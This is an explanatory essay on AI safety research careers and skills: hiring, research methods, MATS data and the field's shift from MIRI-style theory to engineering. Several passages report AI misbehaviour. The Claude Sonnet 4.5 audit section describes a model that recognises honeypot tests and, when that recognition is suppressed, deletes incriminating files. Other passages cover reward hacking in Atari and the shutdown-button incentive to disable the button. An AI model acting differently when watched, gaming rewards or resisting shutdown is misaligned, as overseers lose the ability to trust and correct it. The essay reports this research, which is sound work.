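A service that returns only text and probabilities is little use for interpretability. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American academic project, runs large open-weight models and lets researchers send in code that reads or changes the activations. In the discussion of *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, one participant compared the need for shared effort to the Human Genome Project and suggested NDIF as a project to support. Services like NDIF can't supply the private reward scores that OpenAI used to trace the goblins.

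Hosted services also hide the engineering that some employers want people to learn. One suggestion from MATS Research's interviews was that training programmes should offer shared clusters and large codebases, where participants would submit changes for others to review. Someone who has only used a hosted service may know a great deal about training models and still struggle to work in a company's codebase.

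### Production safety as a separate job

At frontier AI companies, testing a safety idea and building it into a product are different jobs, according to MATS Research. The people who build it into a product have to improve one aspect of a model's behaviour without making others worse. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, 10,000 of them harmful. A change that cuts the share of harmful requests it answers from 20% to 10% prevents 1,000 harmful answers a day. If the same change raises the share of harmless requests it refuses from 1% to 2%, the chatbot also refuses 9,900 more harmless requests a day.

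Research experiments can tolerate much looser checks. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the new model's 95% confidence interval on a test of general ability fell entirely below the original model's. On a 500-question test with scores around 70%, each interval extends about four points either way, so a model could lose nearly eight points and still pass. A loss that large may be acceptable when agents are screening 150 ideas, but a company would be unlikely to release a model that had become that much worse at mathematics.

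MATS Research found that companies rely heavily on their existing engineers for production work, because those engineers already know the company's systems and standards. This work usually requires senior software skills that people build over years in industry, and outsiders have no way to practise on the real systems. Candidates from research fellowships have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they know a subject such as language-model evaluation.

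Google's job advertisements show the same division. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or research, and lists experience of training large models as a bonus. For a role in Gemini safety, Google (2026) wanted someone to design and release safety training for its Gemini models, working directly in the training pipeline. That person would also build a team and bring in methods from the research group. Google DeepMind has also recruited for a group whose work falls between these two roles. The group adapts interpretability methods for production and looks for machine-learning engineers with some hands-on experience of interpretability research.

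These were public advertisements, so companies do seek outside candidates for some production jobs. MATS Research didn't count hires, so its finding doesn't show what share of those jobs goes to existing staff.

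## Which skills do the agendas share, and how well do they transfer?

Interpretability, evaluations, oversight and government testing all depend on skill at running experiments on language models, so this skill transfers better than an engineer's knowledge of one company's codebase, which is much less useful elsewhere.

### The common core of empirical work

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez (2024) roughly weights what he looks for in collaborators. Speed in implementing ideas counts for 45%, getting them to work for 25%, choosing what to work on for 20%, communicating clearly for 5%, and other qualities, such as being easy to work with, for the remaining 5%. Someone at the top of his scale hears an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked. Perez thinks most people can get good at implementing ideas quickly with six to 18 months of practice, and recalls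 being bad at it six months into his own research.

Perez's weights apply to oversight, robustness and similar work, but he explicitly leaves out interpretability. Nanda covers that field in two guides. *How I Think About My Research Process* divides a project into exploring, understanding and distilling the results for others, and *My Research Process* (2025) names truth-seeking, prioritisation and moving fast as the most important mindsets. Both researchers value speed, but Nanda emphasises doubt more, probably because Perez's projects often try to get a model to do something, and a failure there is easier to see than a wrong explanation of a network.

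Perez's advice on testing ideas cheaply is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a researcher wants a language model to write test scenarios in which another model could gain by lying. Perez would try these methods in order:

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models in an ordinary chat window, and rewrite the instructions to prevent the mistakes that turn up.
2. Add between one and ten hand-picked examples of a good scenario.
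3. Fill the prompt with as many good examples as it will hold.
4. Generate several scenarios each time and keep the one that a second model rates highest.
5. Fine-tune a model on good scenarios.
6. Use reinforcement learning, which needs more computing time and more complicated code.

If ten ideas each needed a 16-hour fine-tuning run, testing them all would take 160 hours. If half an hour of chatting per idea showed that six were hopeless, the researcher would spend five hours chatting and 64 hours training. But the quick test can reject a good idea, because some abilities, like those of the password-locked models, may appear only after fine-tuning.

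Perez limits experiments he repeats often to about 16 hours, so that they can run overnight and leave the day for reading the results and changing the code. To stay within that limit, he cuts test sets to 1,000 examples, or even 300. For a score near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 2.9 with 300. Both sizes are large enough to notice a 20-point effect but too small to reliably detect a three-point one.

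Choosing a baseline also helps with debugging. When a classifier chooses between two answers, its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. Guessing 50–50 every time gives −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69. If the loss on new examples never falls below that, something is probably wrong, even if the code ran without an error. Perez also watches accuracy, because it can keep rising while a few very confident mistakes raise the loss.

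Perez's collaborators spend at least two to four weeks writing up each paper, partly because drafting the argument reveals missing experiments. Clear writing also matters during the project. Perez says that leaving one or two details out of a message often makes a result impossible to interpret, and it may be 12 hours before he looks again and the researcher can clear it up.

MAIA, a student AI safety group at MIT, teaches much of this as general research skills. Its reading list includes an essay by Perez, Nanda's advice on writing papers and Christiano's account of his theoretical method.

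### Which agendas use which skills

The ratings below are judgements about typical projects, based on published work and job advertisements. Clear writing is missing because every agenda needs it.

| Skill | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight | Agent foundations | Technical governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging experiment code | Essential | Essential | Essential | Rarely used | Useful |
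| Building data sets and test tasks | Essential | Essential | Essential | Rarely used | Useful |
| Statistics and experimental controls | Essential | Essential | Essential | Rarely used | Useful |
| Working with activations | Essential | Useful | Rarely used | Rarely used | Rarely used |
| Proofs and advanced mathematics | Useful | Rarely used | Rarely used | Essential | Useful |
| Large-scale engineering | Useful | Useful | Useful | Rarely used | Useful |
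| Running studies with people | Rarely used | Useful | Essential | Rarely used | Rarely used |
| Knowledge of law and government | Rarely used | Useful | Rarely used | Rarely used | Essential |

Several "useful" entries combine jobs that need the skill with jobs that don't. A government tester writes code every day, while a ministerial adviser may never write any. METR needs human participants to measure how long its tasks take, but Apollo Research can test for deception without them. Goodfire needed large-scale engineering to collect activations from a trillion-parameter model, but a beginner steering GPT-2 Small doesn't. Oversight researchers need studies with people if a person will be the judge, but not if they only want to know how well models judge.

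The most disputable entry is mathematics in interpretability, since Nanda tells beginners to learn linear algebra and little else in depth. Data from MATS point the other way. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and a language model scored their materials before mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how each score affected an applicant's chances of appearing on at least one mentor's list. Converted into odds, the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher was:

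| Attribute | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant research skill | × 2.2 | × 1.1 | × 1.3 |
| Machine-learning engineering | × 1.3 | × 1.4 | × 1.3 |
| Software engineering | × 1.1 | × 1.2 | × 1.6 |
| Mathematics | × 3.2 | × 0.9 | × 1.2 |
| Soft skills | × 1.2 | × 0.7 | × 1.6 |

Machine-learning engineering counted about equally in every area, which fits the idea of a common core. Mathematics counted heavily only in interpretability. Nanda selects his fellows separately, so these figures describe other mentors' preferences. Those mentors may do more mathematical work, or may take mathematics as a sign of general ability. The figures are also uncertain because mentors ranked only 41 to 60 people in each group, some of those people lacked complete scores, and MATS gives no margins of error. The rankings show whom mentors wanted,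 which may differ from what the work required.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

The best-documented case of interpretability skills solving an evaluator's problem comes from Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic tested the model on 100 artificial scenarios, called honeypots, that tempt an AI agent to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it indicated that the scenario looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model separately, couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates came partly from recognising tests.

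Discarding the runs with such remarks wouldn't have solved the problem, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, interpretability researchers therefore intervened on the activations:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On several tests of misbehaviour, latents for fake or suspicious content were among the ten that had grown most.
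2. They chose 14 directions that might represent recognition of a test. Ten came from autoencoder latents. The other four came from subtracting activations for pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".
3. They steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token, while it worked through the honeypots. They adjusted the strength by trial and error and excluded transcripts that had turned into gibberish.
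4. As a control, they did the same with ten randomly chosen latents.

All 14 directions reduced the model's remarks about testing. The most effective raised misbehaviour from zero to 8–9%, while most produced 1–5% or none. The random latents reduced the remarks less and produced no misbehaviour. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files during a maintenance window. After the researchers suppressed the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

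The 8% figure is the highest of 14 results, each from only 100 scenarios, so it may overstate the model's true rate of misbehaviour. If every direction produced a true rate of 5% and the results were independent, at least one would reach 8% by chance about 85% of the time. The honeypots were also extreme by design, so rates measured on them don't describe ordinary use.

The audit also doesn't show that the model behaved well only because it recognised tests. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same honeypots, but 100 scenarios are too few to distinguish that from 8–9%. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, however, suppressing recognition raised Sonnet 4.5's rate to only a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero in a set about financial crimes. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of the improvement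 over earlier models.

The rise could have other explanations. The latent for fake or suspicious content also makes the model more likely to write words like "fraud", so suppressing it might make the model worse at detecting wrongdoing as well as tests. Anthropic thinks this overlap is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. However, the random latents matched only the autoencoder directions in strength, so they are a weaker control for the prompt pairs. The steered model also deleted the files without its usual reasoning, which could mean that steering had impaired it.

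The researchers then looked for the effect in 1,000 unsteered runs of an earlier version of the model. Four of the latents weakly predicted which runs would go wrong, even among runs where the model hadn't mentioned a test. This supports the main finding, though the latents explained only a small part of the variation.

The core technique is the one in Nanda's beginner exercise with happy and sad prompts. The audit worked because evaluators had already built the scenarios and a way to score them, and interpretability researchers could find information that transcripts alone might not reveal. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

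### How far skills carry from one agenda to another

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) claims that the skills, tools and tastes of interpretability researchers "transfer well" to neglected problems outside classic interpretability. He leads a team that made such a move, so he has seen it firsthand but also has a stake in its success.

**Interpretability and evaluations** are probably the easiest pair to move between. Interpretability researchers already distrust attractive results and know how to design controls, but they have to learn to write tasks without loopholes and keep thousands of test environments running. Evaluators moving to interpretability have to learn linear algebra and how to edit activations, which is roughly the month of basics in Nanda's guide. Some groups combine the two. For example, MATS lists a research stream at Transluce that builds tools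 for both interpretability and behaviour elicitation.

**Evaluations and oversight** share data sets and statistics. An evaluator could start on oversight work almost at once if the judges are models. Studies with human judges require skills that engineering doesn't teach, although nobody seems to have compared studies run by engineers with studies run by trained experimenters. The nearest evidence is that capable technical teams have had trouble with such studies. Wen and colleagues' payments rewarded overconfidence, and participants withheld tasks from METR's follow-up trial. An engineer used to testing language models may not think to plan for people dropping out because they dislike a condition, since models don't do this.

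Interpretability and oversight have less in common beyond code and statistics. Someone who can find a steering vector still has to learn how to recruit and instruct judges. Knowing how to randomise participants doesn't help an experimental psychologist much with analysing a model's middle layers.

The skills needed for evaluations and governance overlap almost completely in government testing, which is much the same job for a different employer. Employers' complaints to MATS about technically strong candidates suggest that the skills overlap less in advice and negotiation. MATS scores governance applicants on analytical communication, rather than on technical execution as it does other applicants.

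Research ability still matters in governance. According to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a better research score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 79% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 66% for communication scores. Mentors ranked none of the 91 applicants with low research scores; at the average rate, they would have ranked about seven. However, these were research fellowships, and doing well in one is different from persuading a ministry to adopt a rule.

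Governance is harder to connect with either interpretability or oversight. Knowing how to train a sparse autoencoder doesn't help someone protect a chip's secret key. Oversight researchers are practiced at writing instructions that strangers will all understand the same way, which should help in drafting standards, but drafting is a small part of a standards expert's job.

**Agent foundations** shares the fewest skills with the other agendas. Experimenters who move into it have to learn to prove original theorems, which usually takes years. Theorists who leave it already know how to define concepts precisely, but they have to learn most of the core experimental skills.

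### What the records of actual moves contain

Fellowships have published the most data on careers, but it mostly covers whether people stay in the field. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 78% of 72 respondents were working on alignment, whether in a job, in an internship or independently. Only 46% of alumni answered, so the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of the others were doing such work. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships and puts the share still working in AI safety at around 80%. Clay judged this quickly, without a formal definition, and calls the result directional.

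Neither source counts moves between agendas, but Clay's data on people who attend more than one programme give a hint. The strongest links are between programmes on the same side of the field, technical or governance. MATS has 29 links with three other technical programmes, and GovAI, a governance organisation, has 29 with the three programmes closest to it. MATS has only four with Talos Network, which Clay places on the governance side. Even those four links may not be changes of agenda, because MATS also has governance fellows.

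MATS uses a rough estimate of how much value research experience loses when someone changes field. It multiplies an applicant's research score by 1 if the experience is directly relevant to the mentor's work, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.60 if it is distant. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tried other multipliers and found none that predicted mentors' rankings noticeably better. But mentors may themselves mark down distant experience, so this test doesn't show whether the discount is justified.

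Mentors' ratings of fellows at work would be better evidence, but applications predict them poorly. Across three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. MATS (2026) also found that a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Most applicants with low scores had already been turned away, so this doesn't show that coding is unimportant. Mentors also tended to rate each fellow high or low on everything, so the ratings can't show which skills a newcomer had and which they lacked.

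The remaining evidence is self-reported. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. A successful move may therefore depend as much on a good reference as on transferable skill. One alumnus in the earlier survey thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck, and that people who join a small, fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced members. Someone who followed the same path today would be joining a much larger field.

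Organisations have changed direction as well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team produced its Gemini shutdown investigation after changing its goal, but nobody has compared the team's output before and after the change. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* records that MATS decided after that programme to reduce the dominance of interpretability, partly by supporting governance mentors, and to screen more applicants for software engineering. These plans change the programme's mix of skills by admitting different people, so they don't show that earlier participants could have learned the new skills.

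## How did demand move from mathematics and philosophy to engineering?

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, advised people who wanted to join its research team to study logic, probability and decision theory. In 2021 an engineer at Anthropic advised people to apply if they could write a substantial change to a major machine-learning library. Much of the shift came from new employers with different problems, but MIRI also began looking for programmers before large language models became useful for research.

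### Stating the problem before there was anything to test

In MIRI's 2014 agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build a system smarter than any human that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the system lets its programmers correct mistakes. Because nobody had a working design for such a system, Soares and Fallenstein thought most of the practical work was "difficult if not impossible" to begin, but that researchers could already work out exactly what problem a safe system would have to solve.

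Soares and Fallenstein wanted a foundation for general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that follows every line of play to the end, labels each final position as a win, loss or draw, and works backwards to the best first move. No computer can finish this search, since with about 30 legal moves in each position, looking just five moves ahead for each side means checking 30¹⁰, or roughly 590 trillion, sequences. But the ideal player defines what programmers' practical shortcuts are meant to approximate.

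The shutdown button, one of the agenda's problems, shows why this work called for mathematicians. Suppose an AI system expects to get 10 points for finishing its task. If it gets nothing for shutting down, it does better by disabling the button. If it gets 20 points for shutting down, it does better by getting somebody to press the button. Giving it the same 10 points either way removes both incentives, but then it has no reason to repair a broken button either. Soares and Fallenstein considered this approach, called utility indifference, only a partial solution. Looking for a better one takes decision theory and hardly any programming.

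Soares and Fallenstein deliberately chose problems that few others were studying, so the agenda was not a full list of what safety would require. They left out program verification (proving that software meets its specification), which they thought crucial, because many people were already working on it. They also set aside most of the philosophical questions, such as whose wishes a superintelligent system ought to follow.

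In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, a reading list for recruits, Soares begins with set theory, computability, logic and probability, and describes the work as "much more like pure mathematics" than software engineering or practical machine learning. The 2014 version dropped machine learning, algorithms and functional programming, which had been on an older list. When a reader of the *MIRI research guide* asked why it recommended no AI textbook, Soares replied that modern AI was useful to know but wasn't needed to understand MIRI's research at the time.

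Another reader, who was trying to build a general AI at home, thought this was a serious mistake, because a theory might rest on simplifications that no real program could satisfy. The reader compared research to searching for a route. With ten choices at each of six steps, searching only forwards may mean considering a million routes, while searching from both ends and meeting in the middle takes about 2,000. The reader concluded that theorists and programmers should work towards each other. Soares answered that nobody could yet say precisely what safe behaviour was, so researchers were still looking for the destination. He also said that MIRI would have liked to try several approaches at once, but its research team had only three people.

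MIRI soon widened its approach. A later version of the guide recommends courses in statistics and machine learning, and a note from September 2016 mentions a second research agenda on machine learning. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* is about how to make future systems behave as intended if they have a lot in common with present ones.

### Experiments with robots and video games

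That same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) presented five problems as "ready for experimentation today". Its main example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (a side effect), or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying things out (unsafe exploration). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision.

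Soares and Fallenstein had much the same worry, that an agent would take control of what it observes instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They concluded that the field needed a better formal measure of how well an agent performs. Amodei and colleagues instead proposed experiments, which require people who can train an agent and see how it cheats. They also thought that talk of superintelligence often led to imprecise speculation, and that researchers could study accidents productively without it.

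Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, studied tasks whose goal is hard to write as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Their method works like this:

1. The robot moves around, and the software picks two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches both and chooses the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
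4. The robot trains to earn a high score from the reward model, and the cycle repeats.

If the reward model gives the clips total scores of A and B, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability

P = e^A / (e^A + e^B).

With A = 2 and B = 1, P is about 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%. Their contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so the 700 comparisons in a typical robotics experiment took between 35 and 58 minutes. The robot learned its backflip from about an hour of feedback.

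Statisticians had used this formula since 1952, so the mathematics was familiar. Most of the difficulty was engineering. The robot, the collection of human comparisons and the reward model all had to run at the same time, and the reward kept changing while the robot was learning from it. Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that still work when the reward changes, and averaged several reward models to get steadier scores.

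Christiano and colleagues cite experiments in learning from human feedback going back to 2009, five years before MIRI's agenda, though the earlier methods worked only on much simpler tasks. Some of the field's early work was therefore empirical, even if the people doing it didn't always describe it as AI safety.

### From a doctorate to six weeks of practice

Careers advice changed in two steps. Leike's *AI safety syllabus* (2016), written for 80,000 Hours, put machine learning first and listed formal logic among the "more remotely related" subjects. But Leike still recommended courses in mathematics and theoretical computer science over applied computing, and considered a PhD "usually a prerequisite" for a research job. His suggested reading on open problems included both *Concrete Problems* and MIRI's agenda. In 2016, then, a student could reasonably prepare for either kind of work.

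The second step lowered the credentials required. In 2018, 80,000 Hours published *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, a guide by Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at the AI research group Google Brain. She wrote it for software engineers who had a technical bachelor's degree or comparable experience and could pass a Google programming interview. Some safety teams would hire such engineers even if they knew nothing about machine learning. For other jobs, she recommended at least 200 hours of practice implementing and debugging known algorithms, and told readers they didn't need to invent anything new or read all the latest papers.

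Her example was Daniel Ziegler, who left a PhD programme at Stanford and joined OpenAI's safety team after about six weeks of full-time preparation. He and a housemate read 20 to 30 papers on reinforcement learning, spending about two hours on each. They spent most of the remaining time rebuilding a handful of the algorithms. They tested each one first on very easy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and then on Atari games. When an algorithm performed badly, they searched the code for mistakes before adjusting its settings.

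Ziegler's six weeks is a misleading figure for most people, because he was already a strong programmer with a computer science degree from MIT. Still, it was much less than the six years his PhD might have taken. In *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he describes his job as turning researchers' ideas into working prototypes. His team was trying to extend learning from human feedback to language, two years before GPT-3. Olsson warns in the same interview that AI safety is "not one thing", since proving theorems about decisions is a completely different kind of work from training agents.

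*Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (Bye, 2019) reports that many software engineers were asking Carey, a safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, how to leave their jobs and apply for engineering work in AI safety.

### MIRI's programmers

MIRI also wanted programmers. The *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* expressed interest in "exceptional software engineers", and MIRI later described 2017 as a year of new projects that relied much more on hands-on programming. Nate Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by adding a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", but now thought it could use excellent engineers from many backgrounds. Applicants had to be as capable as a very good Google programmer, though they didn't need a PhD, machine learning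 experience or previous research.

MIRI's programming was different from Ziegler's. MIRI hoped to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains almost every neural network, with something people could understand from the start. It wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language in which programs look rather like mathematical definitions. MIRI's *December 2018 newsletter* (2018) announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer, and James Payor, a medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics who had spent three years at a software start-up. The two kinds of employer still competed for some of the same people, and MIRI had also offered Ziegler a job.

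In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected this research to end soon. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he said it had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong, but he thought progress had been too slow given how soon very capable AI might arrive.

Soares was giving up on the programming-heavy project from 2017, not on MIRI's mathematics. Agent foundations work had continued alongside that project, and the same update highlights two new pieces of theory: a framework by Scott Garrabrant for describing agents that have no fixed boundary with the world, and Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism", developed with Alex Appel for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false.

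### What GPT-3 changed

Before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, safety researchers who wanted to study persuasion or dishonesty in language often had to use a substitute for the AI system, such as Irving and Askell's human debaters. GPT-3 could attempt a wide range of tasks in ordinary English, so researchers could ask it a question and study how it went wrong.

GPT-3 was also far harder to run than an agent that plays Atari games. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's best data-centre GPU in May 2020 had 40 gigabytes of memory, so at least nine were needed to hold the model.

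Andy Jones (2021), in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, drew the consequences for hiring. Jones worked at Anthropic, which was short of engineers, and had heard the same from several other safety organisations. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. GPT-3 may not be a threat to humanity, but it plausibly has some of the same problems as future systems that could be.
2. Solving those problems in GPT-3 will plausibly help researchers solve them later.
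3. Researchers who could once only predict what might go wrong can therefore run experiments.
4. These experiments need a great deal of custom software, from hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code.
5. Few people in AI safety had learned to work on software of that size, so a shortage of engineers was holding the research back.

The first two steps are the least certain, as Jones acknowledges. A fix for a weak model may fail on a stronger one, as happened when Anthropic tried one of its AI agents' training methods on Claude Sonnet 4. But a researcher who doubts the second step can test it only by running experiments, which also requires engineers. The fourth step applied mainly to organisations that trained and ran their own large models. Someone sending questions to a company's model over the internet needed only a short script.

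Jones also thought that the old division of labour, in which researchers build a quick prototype and engineers tidy it up afterwards, was breaking down. With large models, the prototype itself takes serious engineering. He pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, and that one of Anthropic's purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the code that lets programs on different computers call each other. He worried that good engineers were applying for research jobs because they expected engineering to be dull, and then doing badly in interviews that tested other skills.

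Jones suggested a test for applicants, which was whether they could write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library with a few weeks' work. He chose it because it resembled his and his colleagues' daily work. Anyone good enough to contribute to PyTorch, a widely used library, was probably good enough to contribute to Anthropic's own code. When he met people in person, he also asked for their thoughts on AI and the future and looked for a well-considered answer.

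Anthropic had only two firm requirements, that people be great software engineers and easy to get on with. Jones listed other things its engineers often had, such as experience with distributed or numerical systems and the ability to read machine-learning papers, but several engineers had one or none of these. He didn't mention a doctorate. Compared with Leike's advice five years earlier, Jones's list replaces academic training almost entirely with industrial experience.

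One reader asked whether the test included thinking of a worthwhile change, since that requires knowing the library and its weaknesses well. Another complained that "great" was too vague. Jones replied that he and other engineers had tried to define it exactly but missed the point, because much of the skill is tacit. A software developer who knew no machine learning asked how far away they were. Jones estimated a few months of full-time study for someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability.

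Jones was recruiting, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage. In a note added to Olsson's guide in February 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote that the need for engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, but it cited Jones's article, so the note is only weak confirmation.

### Courses and bootcamps

People who fell short of Jones's test needed somewhere to practise. MIRI had already offered a retraining programme in 2018 that helped skilled programmers take time off work to study. In January 2022 Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, held the first of its three-week bootcamps in Berkeley, where participants wrote parts of modern language models themselves. By 2023 ARENA, a programme in London, was teaching similar material.

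These courses could help a good programmer learn faster, but they were too short to make someone a good programmer. Even at 60 hours a week, three weeks come to 180 hours, slightly less than Olsson's minimum for learning to implement and debug algorithms. She was also writing for people who could already pass a Google interview.

Other courses taught the ideas behind the field instead of programming. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* describes a discussion course, planned for early 2022, as likely to be most useful to people with backgrounds in mathematics, computer science or machine learning, though newcomers to machine learning could also follow it. A graduate of that course might understand why debate could help people supervise AI but be unable to train a debater, while a graduate of an engineering bootcamp might be able to build a language model without knowing which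 experiments are worth running.

### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI's next change of direction was towards policy rather than engineering. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. Bourgon thought policy work was also very unlikely to succeed, but had better odds than any other plan he knew of.

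At least one person at MIRI disagreed, arguing in a footnote to the announcement that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. This person wanted MIRI to hire more people for experiments and to do technical work that would support safety standards. A reader commented that staff MIRI had recruited for their technical knowledge might lack the skills for outreach and policy.

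MIRI responded partly by recruiting different people, and made expanding its communications team a major focus for 2024. Harlan Stewart, a former mathematics and programming instructor who joined that team, announced a new technical governance group. The group was hiring researchers and technical writers and aimed to reach five to eight people by the end of the year. At the end of June, the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI, the best-known employer of alignment theorists, to continue working on theory as independent researchers.

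### Why did the demand change?

Demand moved to engineering mainly because there were now models worth testing. Jones gives this as the reason for the shortage of engineers, and the timing fits if these models include the game-playing and robotic agents of 2016 and 2017. GPT-3 can't have started the shift, because Olsson published her guide 18 months before its release. Amodei and colleagues had already cited progress in reinforcement learning and the growing autonomy of AI systems as reasons to study accidents. GPT-3 later changed which engineering skills were scarce. Ziegler had prepared by rebuilding algorithms that play Atari, while Jones hoped for people who had kept large systems running across many machines.

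A second explanation, that theory stalled and employers gave up on it, helps to explain why MIRI moved into policy, but not why OpenAI or Anthropic wanted engineers. In MIRI's 2024 update, Bourgon wrote that the whole field, MIRI included, had made little progress relative to what was needed. But the dates don't fit the wider shift. MIRI started looking for programmers in 2017, when it was still enthusiastic about its theory, and the reason Soares gave in 2018 was that the new projects could use more people. The project he abandoned in 2020 was the one that relied on programming. Disappointment also didn't make MIRI more like the AI companies, since its leaders were just as pessimistic about most other approaches.

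Jobs did move towards AI companies. In 2014 MIRI's research team had three members, so it had never had many jobs for mathematicians. In 2018 Soares counted four dedicated technical safety teams, two of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jones's list of places to apply, as later revised, has three AI companies and two smaller research organisations, but not MIRI. MIRI often sent applicants to Redwood if they didn't fit its own unusual research. Total demand could therefore move towards engineering even if no employer decided it needed fewer mathematicians.

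The effect of funding on this shift is harder to trace. MIRI wasn't short of money when it changed course in 2020. It had received roughly $6.4 million that year and decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. None of these sources compares spending on theory with spending on experiments over the decade, so it's unclear from them whether funders led the shift or followed it. The companies also owned the largest models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their money from the effect of having models to test.

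The idea that newcomers changed the field by bringing different training has the least support. Carey's experience suggests that plenty of programmers were interested by 2019. One of Jones's readers was surprised to hear of a shortage, because most people at the Boston and San Francisco Bay Area meetups the reader attended seemed to be software engineers. Jones answered that some of these engineers didn't know they were wanted, that many lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems, and that Anthropic was looking for "very, very good" engineers. If the supply of programmers had driven the change, employers should have found it easy to hire them.

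## Can theorists retrain for experiments on language models?

Several well-known alignment theorists have become experimenters. Some dropped their theories and took up new problems, while others built experiments to test theirs. Those who test their theories can use more of what they already know, but both groups have to work with code and messy data.

### Leaving theory behind

Jan Leike, whose 2016 syllabus appears in the previous section, wrote his doctoral thesis on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as an explanation of its surroundings and takes a weighted average of their predictions. It then searches all possible sequences of actions for the most rewarding one. Nobody can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it. Leike showed, for example, that AIXI isn't optimal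 in any objective sense, because its behaviour depends on which idealised computer the definition assumes.

Leike then spent about six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, intending to continue with theory, before moving to DeepMind. He told Wiblin and Harris in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018) that he had come to see experiments as more valuable and easier to make progress with. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he explains that neural networks' success at Atari games and Go had convinced him that deep reinforcement learning was promising. But it had very little theory to build on, and many able people had already tried to develop some, so he switched to experiments.

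His work on AIXI gave him a useful general picture of an advanced agent as something that learns a model of the world and plans with it. The technical details he had needed for publication were less useful in his new work, and he thinks getting lost in them was a mistake. The new work produced a different kind of finding: an agent trained on human feedback to play the Atari game Hero learned to stand beside a spider, start shooting, and turn away so that it missed. The reward model rewarded the shot as if it would hit, so the agent could keep earning reward by repeating this indefinitely.

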